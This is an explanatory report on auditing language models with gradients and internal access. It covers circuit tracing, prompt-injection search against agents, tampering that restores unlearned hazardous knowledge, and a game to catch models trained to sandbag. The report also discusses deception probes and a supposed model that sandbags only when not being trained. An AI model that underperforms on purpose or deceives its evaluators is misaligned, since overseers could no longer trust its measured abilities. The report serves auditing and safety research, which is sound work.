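Attribution patching can miss a large effect completely because gradients are local. For example, suppose the target is *m* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*). Patching *a* from 2 to 0 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, so *m* falls from 1 to 0. But *m* is flat for all values of *a* above 1, so its gradient at *a* = 2 is 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts no effect, which would lead an auditor to dismiss *a* even though it completely determines *m*.

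Integrating the gradient along the path fixes the error. The gradient is 0 at *a* = 1.75 and 1.25, and 1 at 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in *a*, −2, gives the true effect of −1.

The estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. For a patch from 0 to 2, the gradient at the start is 1, so the estimate is 2 when the true effect is 1. Estimating in both directions takes only one more backward pass, and a large disagreement between the two estimates is a good reason to patch the component directly.

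Attention has flat regions of the same kind. If a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change barely moves that weight, but a large change might shift it entirely to another token. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching badly underestimated the effects of many queries and keys, the numbers that determine where a head attends. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

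Opposing effects cause a different error. Suppose a component raises the target by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.9, the estimate is the direct effect of 1.0. An 80-layer model needs 80 more backward passes, or about half that if some intermediate results are reused.

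Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models, open research models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less compute than any of the gradient-free shortcuts they tried, and AtP* improved on it. One shortcut patches random groups of components and compares the average effect with and without each component. Another patches fixed blocks and examines the most influential ones more closely. Both assume that the effects of separate patches roughly add up. They needed more compute than the gradient methods but less than patching every component individually, so an auditor who has write access but no gradients can use them instead of patching every component.

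The researchers recommend patching the highest-ranked components directly to check the estimates. This exposes components that only looked important, but it misses important ones that the estimates ranked near the bottom. They also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. An auditor who wants to report that no other component matters much needs a limit like this, and calculating it requires write access.

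### How close the estimates come to real patches

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task, using open models with up to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and at least 41% on tasks that involved recalling facts. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but its estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked only 27th, so checking just the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

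Their correction adds the second term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀ*H*δ, which is found by differentiating the gradient once more. On a task like the one with John and Mary, this cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to under 4%. For Pythia-410M, however, the correction raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the approximation. Even with five steps, the error was 18%. On factual recall, five steps only reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 53% to 49%.

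Integrated gradients also had an error of 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M after ten steps. This is surprising, because with enough steps the integral should equal the true effect. It suggests that auditors should still check their results when they use a more sophisticated gradient method.

Correcting the estimate for one component also takes more compute than patching it. The correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching needs a single forward pass and measures the effect exactly. An auditor who can change activations would therefore usually do better to patch. The one-step correction is more useful to an auditor who can get gradients but can't change activations, provided the server allows second derivatives. Zhang and Wang also describe a compromise called Guided-AP, which uses a few real patches to learn the estimate's systematic errors and then corrects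 the other scores.

#### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) improves the estimate by modifying the backward pass. The model runs forward as usual, but in the backward pass RelP treats the attention weights, the scaling factors that normalise activations and part of each neuron's response as constants. The gradient therefore passes through a linear version of the model that gives the same output on that prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects.

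To test the result, the researchers set every neuron outside the chosen group to its average value and checked whether the original model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten. However, to use RelP, an auditor must be able to change the rules of the backward pass, so an interface that returns only ordinary gradients would not support it.

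Different gradient methods tend to agree on the most important components and disagree further down the list. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that in Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons in the final circuit in their top 35. Two versions of RelP that treated later feedforward blocks differently shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. Claims about a few top neurons are therefore much safer than claims about a complete list of a thousand.

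### Circuit tracing, step by step

The methods above can score every component without showing how the components work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), which produces a diagram of the intermediate steps behind one output.

The method starts by training a substitute for the model's feedforward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder has features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but uses them to approximate each block's output from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the feedforward blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

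A replacement model built with transcoders is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt. Freezing also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so a gradient within the local model measures it exactly.

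Backward passes then provide the connections, or edges, of the attribution graph. The software takes a target, which is either a possible output token or an active feature, and runs a backward pass from it through the original model. It blocks the gradient at the feedforward outputs, attention weights and normalisation factors, which leaves only direct influences. The result is a weight from every earlier feature to the target, and each edge is

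edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight

If one earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, its edge is 0.8. Another with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.1 has an edge of −0.3. If the target has no other inputs, it receives a total of 0.5.

A complete graph takes one backward pass for every active feature. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would take about 235,000 backward passes. The software can avoid most of these passes by starting at the output and following only the most influential features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to 7,500 features, partly because larger ones are hard to fit in memory.

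The software then prunes the graph. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, but the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones. Finally, they change the features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate Texas step, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

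#### When the graphs are useful

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged usefulness themselves, and the cases they published are successes. Even so, the low rate is a reason not to write an audit plan that depends on explaining a particular answer with a graph.

Some of the failures occur because attention weights are frozen, which hides why the model attended to a token. For example, on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph connected the answer to features for option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs also include only active features by default, so they can miss cases where the important step was suppressing a feature.

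Transcoders can fail on unusual prompts, including the kind auditors often need to examine. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

A readable graph still describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers. The researchers treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions, so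 an auditor needs write access as well as gradients.

Training the transcoder is another obstacle. Like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it can be trained on stored activations, but they have to come from every layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end GPU. The largest run for Haiku used activations from about 16 billion tokens. Few auditors could collect that much from a closed model, so most would have to rely on a transcoder from the developer.

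### What later work has changed

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and researchers have since tackled several of its limitations. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention weights through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also traces why each attention head attends where it does.

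The most useful change for audits may be that researchers can now trace circuits without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues used RelP to build graphs directly from neurons and repeated the experiment on cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate state, and steering those neurons could change the answer. Because neurons are part of the original model, this approach requires no transcoder training and introduces no error terms. On their grammar benchmark, Arora and colleagues also found neuron circuits as compact as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons may still be harder to label, since transcoder features scored substantially better on automated measures of interpretability in an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues.

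Other researchers have adapted the graphs to compare models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. It uses one graph to examine why the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders its answer. The features behind this behavior seemed to rely mainly on representations the base model already had. An auditor could use the same approach to study what safety training changed, if the developer provided both versions of the model.

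Reading graphs by hand is slow, so *ADAG* (2026) automates their description. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) instead trains a classifier on the shape of the graph. It studies models that answer from retrieved documents, and finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected steps of a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. Such tools could let auditors check many more outputs, but each output would still need its own backward passes.

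### Whether gradients are indispensable

An auditor with general write access can calculate any activation gradient without a backward pass by using finite differences, a crude method that changes one number at a time. For an activation of 10,000 numbers, this takes one ordinary run plus one for each number, or 10,001 forward passes.

Rounding makes finite differences harder to compute accurately. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the spacing between numbers near 3 is about 0.016. Adding 0.001 to an activation of 3 therefore changes nothing, but adding much more may introduce error from curvature. To avoid this, the server might have to run the model at higher precision.

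An auditor who wants to know the effect of one particular patch can make that patch without calculating 10,000 slopes. Finite differences are worth considering only when the auditor needs the gradient itself, for example to compare many possible changes to the same activation.

Circuit tracing can also be done without gradients, though the method is less obvious. Because the frozen model is linear, the auditor can add a feature's contribution in a forward pass, hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and feedforward outputs at their stored values, and measure the effect on every later feature. One forward pass gives all the edges leaving a feature, while one backward pass gives all the edges entering it. The two approaches take a similar number of passes for a complete graph, but the backward approach takes far fewer when the auditor wants only the main causes of one output. Someone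 with the weights could also calculate the edges by multiplying matrices along every path between two features.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) avoids both patching and gradients by using equations that separate each component's contribution as it passes through the model. It also points out that gradient methods need a target with a useful slope. A score of 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the auditor has to replace it with something smoother, such as the log-probability of a particular refusal. Patching works with either score. It also works with behaviour that appears only after hundreds of generated tokens, whereas an ordinary backward pass can't follow the effect of a change through the random choice of each token.

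None of the methods here needs gradients in principle if the auditor has general write access and enough computing power. Direct patching is feasible for a few thousand components and is more accurate. Searching billions of neurons is practical only with gradients, and the auditor still needs write access to check what the search finds. Without write access, gradients are the main source of causal evidence about internal components, and the auditor has to accept estimates that may be badly wrong.

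| Method | Access needed | Gradient-free substitute | Extra cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Gradients with respect to embeddings | Replace each token and compare log-probabilities | About 1,000 forward passes for a 1,000-token prompt |
| Integrated gradients on a prompt | Gradients at 20 to 300 blended inputs | Replace tokens, or use finite differences at each blended input | About 1,000 forward passes, or about 8 million per blended input with 8,000-number embeddings |
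| Attribution patching | Read access and activation gradients | Activation patching, with write access | One forward pass per component, or 100,000 for 100 layers and 1,000 tokens |
| AtP* | The same, plus attention queries and keys and control over the backward pass | Activation patching, singly or in groups | One forward pass per component, fewer with groups |
| RelP on neurons | Read access and a modified backward pass | Activation patching of each neuron | Up to billions of forward passes |
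| Circuit tracing | Transcoder, read access and a modified backward pass | Forward passes through the frozen model, with write access | Little for a complete graph, much more for the causes of one output |
| Full gradient of one activation | One forward and one backward pass | Finite differences, with write access | 10,001 forward passes for 10,000 numbers |

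## Searching for failures and retraining the model with gradients

Gradients can also guide an optimisation, in which a program makes a small change to a prompt, an activation or the weights, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. Auditors can search this way for failures that ordinary testing misses, or bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. Weight gradients also help to estimate which training examples influenced an output.

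### Searching for prompts that make a model fail

Sampling more replies to the same prompts can't reveal a failure that only a different prompt would trigger. In a gradient-guided search, the auditor chooses a failure, such as an agent sending an email its user never requested, and a target quantity that rises as the failure becomes more likely. The auditor then uses input gradients to choose which prompt changes to try. The gradients are only a rough guide because they estimate the effect of small changes, while a search over text has to swap whole tokens.

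Casper and colleagues point out that these searches often find strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

An auditor needs input gradients to run a gradient-based search for failures directly, but the developer could instead run it on the auditor's instructions and return the prompts it found. Ordinary query access is enough to confirm that those prompts cause failures. If the search found nothing, the auditor would need logs showing how long it ran and what it tried.

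#### Output-only search by a language model

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison, and it offers little evidence that gradients help. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The study combined 20 ordinary user tasks with malicious goals to make 80 test cases, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

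The best gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Another language model, which wrote attacks, read the agent's responses and revised its attempts, succeeded 45.2% of the time using only the agent's outputs. The gradients seemed to contribute nothing, since on two groups of tasks, choosing tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% with gradients.

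However, Hofer and colleagues tested only one gradient method, on models with 4 billion weights. GPT-5, which is far more capable than Qwen3-4B, wrote the attacks. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote attacks meant to work across many tasks, their success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below that of the gradient search. An auditor testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to write the attacks, and when GPT-5 wrote attacks against itself, under 5% succeeded.

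Auditors should still start with output-only search, since it takes few resources and needs no special access. But the gradient search did as well or better on one group of office tasks, which is a reason to run both when possible.

#### Search on a stand-in model

An auditor without access to a closed model's gradients can search an open-weight model, called a surrogate, instead. In 2024, Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had come from surrogates.

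Using attacks developed on one model against others now looks less reliable. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-based attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. On larger Qwen models, 22% to 36% of the attacks worked, but the success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Despite these low rates, the closed models may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared 60 detectors of fake images and found that attacks transferred better between detectors with a shared architecture or shared training data. Testing with one surrogate could miss weaknesses that another would expose. The same may well be true of language models, since attacks on them transferred much better within the Qwen family. A developer could therefore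 help auditors by giving them gradient access to a smaller model from the same family as the one under audit.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it occurs, and rare failures matter when a model answers billions of requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. Across 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

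Repeated sampling soon becomes impractical. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% takes roughly 100 billion runs, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The auditor samples from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification:

estimated probability = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*y*ᵢ) / *q*(*y*ᵢ)] × Φ(*y*ᵢ)

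Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the reply *y*ᵢ under the original and modified models, and Φ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the modified model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each failing reply is 100,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is (1/1,000) × 100 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

Angell and colleagues made the modified model by steering activations, which requires write access and log-probabilities but no gradients. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling would have for failures with probabilities as low as about one in 10,000.

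Yang and colleagues instead used weight gradients to train the modified model. Their loss rewards a smooth stand-in for the failure and penalises drifting too far from the original model. Including training, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. They tested it on models with up to 2.6 billion weights, and most of the "failures" were appearances of a particular token, chosen because the researchers could calculate its true probability. Real failures, such as an agent deleting a database, may lack a convenient stand-in to train on.

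A developer could run this method for an auditor through an interface that accepts a custom loss and returns each reply's log-probability under both models. But if the modified model never fails in one of the ways the original can, the estimate will probably be too low, and the auditor may not be able to tell from the samples.

Auditors can measure some rare failures from a model's outputs alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often prompts trigger extremely long replies, and applied their method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method estimates the rate in stages. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce replies over 1,000 tokens, and a fifth of prompts like those produce replies over 5,000, then the overall rate for the longer replies is 2%. The method needs a score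 that measures partial progress towards the failure. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from an open model's embeddings, so the results can help compare models but don't predict rates in real use.

Importance sampling returns zero when it finds no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also tested a method that can give a positive estimate without finding any. It fits a statistical distribution to activations or logits from ordinary runs and extrapolates to rare values. On models with up to four layers, this method beat plain sampling but did worse than gradient-guided importance sampling. The extrapolation also depends on assumptions about the distribution that an auditor can't easily check for rare values.

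### What different kinds of fine-tuning access allow

What matters in fine-tuning is how much of the training the auditor controls:

| Access | What the auditor controls | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine-tuning service | The training examples and perhaps a few settings | Training on correct answers to a test |
| Custom loss | Also the quantity that training minimises | Training a model to fail more often while keeping it close to the original |
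| Full control of the weights | Any change to the weights, with or without gradients | Adding random noise, removing weights or changing the training method |

The developer can provide all of these on its own servers, as Tinker does for a custom loss. A fixed service may reject the examples an auditor most needs, so Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning in their list of access methods. They also warn that if an auditor's training data leaked, it could help others misuse a model.

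### Using model tampering to estimate the worst case

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's internals could reveal what future prompts might extract from it. They used "unlearned" models, whose developers have tried to remove specific knowledge through training. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, saved eight versions from each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65.

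They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or activations, removing some weights, or fine-tuning it. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

Representation rerouting, one of the best unlearning methods, cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised this to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor who could only send prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

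The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also used a private UK AI Security Institute prompt attack, which only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Auditors can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, since it did worse than the private attack on five models.

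Some of the gain might have come from teaching the model new biology, since the training data included biology papers. However, each fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. This fast recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

One unlearning method, TAR, resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but its models often struggled to write fluently. A low score after tampering may only mean that the model works badly, so auditors should also measure general ability. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardising such tests, measures both.

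An auditor can run ordinary fine-tuning attacks through a fixed service that accepts their examples. Perturbing activations requires activation gradients and write access to the activations, or a developer willing to run the optimisation. Gradients suit a search over activations better than one over tokens, because activations can change by tiny amounts. But there may be no real prompt that produces the activations the search finds, so when a model fails under a perturbation, the auditor still doesn't know whether any user could cause that failure.

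The study covers versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the 64-out-of-65 result may not carry over to much larger ones. A high score after fine-tuning measures a direct risk if users can download or fine-tune the model, but it may overstate what they can obtain if they can only send prompts.

### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could catch models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and another team had to tell them apart. Because some of the models were harmless, the game penalised false alarms, unlike an earlier game in which auditors looked for a hidden objective.

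One sandbagger, Cedar, was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking exercise. Some models also had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and use probes, but couldn't use gradients or train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

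In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained models on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether the models' scores rose. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one harmless model, but the auditors now wrongly cleared Oak, so only two of their five final verdicts were right.

The final score understates how useful fine-tuning was. The auditors ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercise. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a single example was enough to restore the hidden performance of both sandbaggers on every task where they underperformed.

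Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, so it was much less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. It raised one harmless model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, and the auditors still suspected that model. Even Oak's 35-point rise was misleading, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. The auditors tested the model at several stages of training and kept the stage with the largest gain, which probably made false alarms more likely.

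#### How probes and prompts compared

In the first phase, deception probes scored Cedar clearly higher than the known harmless model. This was useful evidence, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also reacted to double negatives and gave no useful signal for Oak. Testing different prompts worked less well, since some harmless models improved more than Cedar did.

After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt sandbagging and doesn't require gradients. On average, the best score across noise levels was 9.4% above the starting score for tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 3.8% above it for tasks where it wasn't. That difference was too small for an auditor to reliably tell whether a model was sandbagging on a task.

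The experiment has only five models and one team of auditors, who saw the same models in both phases, so it can't establish how often fine-tuning would catch a sandbagging model. The models were also trained directly to underperform, and their full performance might be easier to restore than that of a model that began sandbagging without such training.

#### What a failed elicitation means

A fixed fine-tuning service would be enough for the single-example method if it accepts one example, trains on it many times and lets the auditor test intermediate versions of the model. A developer could also run the training on examples from the auditor.

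If a model's score doesn't rise, the auditor has evidence only about the task used in training. Training Cedar on one task often restored its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its performance in the hacking exercise. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't restore either sandbagging model's performance. A more capable model could also perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

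Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the relevant tasks to remove possible sandbagging. This largely avoids the problem of false alarms for an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do, but it is not enough for one who must report whether the model was hiding its abilities.

Good examples may also be hard to obtain. Good answers to open-ended research tasks are difficult to write, and training a reasoning model on another model's answers may disrupt how it reasons.

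### Tracing an output back to training data

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training example counted slightly more or less during training. An auditor could use them to ask whether a threatening reply came from fiction, news reports or the developer's own fine-tuning data. The standard formula is:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on the training example *z*, *f* is the target quantity, such as the log-probability of the reply, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The Hessian, *H*, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. The gradient on the right measures how the loss on the example changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this into an estimate of how the example shifts the weights, with larger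 shifts in directions where the average loss is flatter. The gradient on the left converts that shift into a change in *f*.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and always predicts that number. Its training examples are 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each is half the squared error. Training sets θ to the average, 3. For the example 6, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and *H* is 1. If *f* is the prediction itself, its gradient is 1, so the example's influence on *f* is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3.

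Each example counts for a third of the average loss, so the estimated effect of removing the 6 is 3 × (−1/3) = −1. By this estimate, the prediction should fall from 3 to 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula assumes a small change.

#### Why the curvature needs an approximation

For a model with 70 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The EK-FAC method treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 128 million in total. Calculating them requires forward and backward passes on a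 sample of text.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with at least 810 million weights. It covers only pretrained models, so its results concern how a model became able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave that one over others. The models were also smaller than the assistant whose replies they were used to study, and influence patterns varied considerably with size, so the results may not apply to that assistant.

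*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. In a test on a model with about 1.6 million weights, limiting the calculation to feedforward blocks lowered its accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. This saved only one second, reducing the time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds after about an hour of preparation. Accuracy on such a small model is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a frontier model.

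#### What the auditor would need

Influence functions require weight gradients for both the output and the training examples, as well as the curvature approximation. Besides access to the model, the auditor needs the training data or someone who can run the calculation on it. The developer is best placed to run it. The auditor could choose the outputs to investigate and receive a ranked list of training passages with their scores, without seeing any gradients or the rest of the data.

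An auditor could also search the training data for passages similar to the output, which needs no gradients. This would find close copies but could miss passages that influenced the model in less obvious ways.

The training data may be the cause even if the list contains nothing alarming. Scoring every passage in a large training set takes a lot of compute, so the developer may score only some and miss the important ones. The influence may also be spread across thousands of passages, none of which stands out. The developer could test suspected passages directly by leaving them out and retraining a small model, or by repeating only the fine-tuning stage without them if they came from that stage.

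## Judging how much deeper access improves an audit

A developer who is asked for gradient access can reasonably want to know how much it would improve the audit. Charnock and colleagues write that full white-box access "enables the most accurate evaluations", mainly because it gives evaluators more methods to choose from. But more methods don't necessarily lead to better verdicts. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether deeper access helps by giving auditors different kinds of access to the same models and comparing the results.

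### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see (from its output back to its first hidden layer), how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train. They tested every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well. If an auditor with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and a lot of access, each resource can replace the other, and the experiment measures how much of one makes up for having less of the other.

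The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The simulated auditors made between 4 and 100 queries to small classifiers trained on synthetic data. For probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

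An auditor could also estimate the gap without a probe, by comparing the two groups' rates directly. With 50 queries per group and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. An auditor who needs a precise figure for a gap like this should usually ask for more queries before asking for activations.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, reached a similar result with AI auditors. They simulated a network that predicts deaths from a type of stroke, and trained it on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for running calculations, identified this group in all three runs with the network's weights and all three with only its predictions. A simple script that searched every combination of up to three patient characteristics, with an optional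 age limit, also found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70. However, this network has only 11 inputs, so an auditor can test it thoroughly from outside, which is impossible with a language model's prompts.

#### When more queries can't help

In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence.

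They measured detection by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Auditors who saw only a yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it.

On average, the logit raised the score by 0.08 and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. Even with these gains, the average score was only about 0.69. The simulated developer also returned genuine activations from the substituted input, and a developer willing to forge them might be harder to catch. Cryptographic proof of what the server ran would be stronger evidence.

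### What one hidden layer is worth for detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple factual statements were true, and in some runs the system prompt told them to deceive the user. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. It trained a probe on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts.

On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit by requesting access to that layer alone. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUROC.

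With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that auditors achieved with 100 transcripts and one layer. By this measure, one layer was worth more than a thirtyfold increase in data. But the average conceals large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
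|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

The extra transcripts helped more than access to the hidden layer on Mistral, about as much on Gemma, and far less on Qwen. How well transcripts substitute for that access on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well they will on another.

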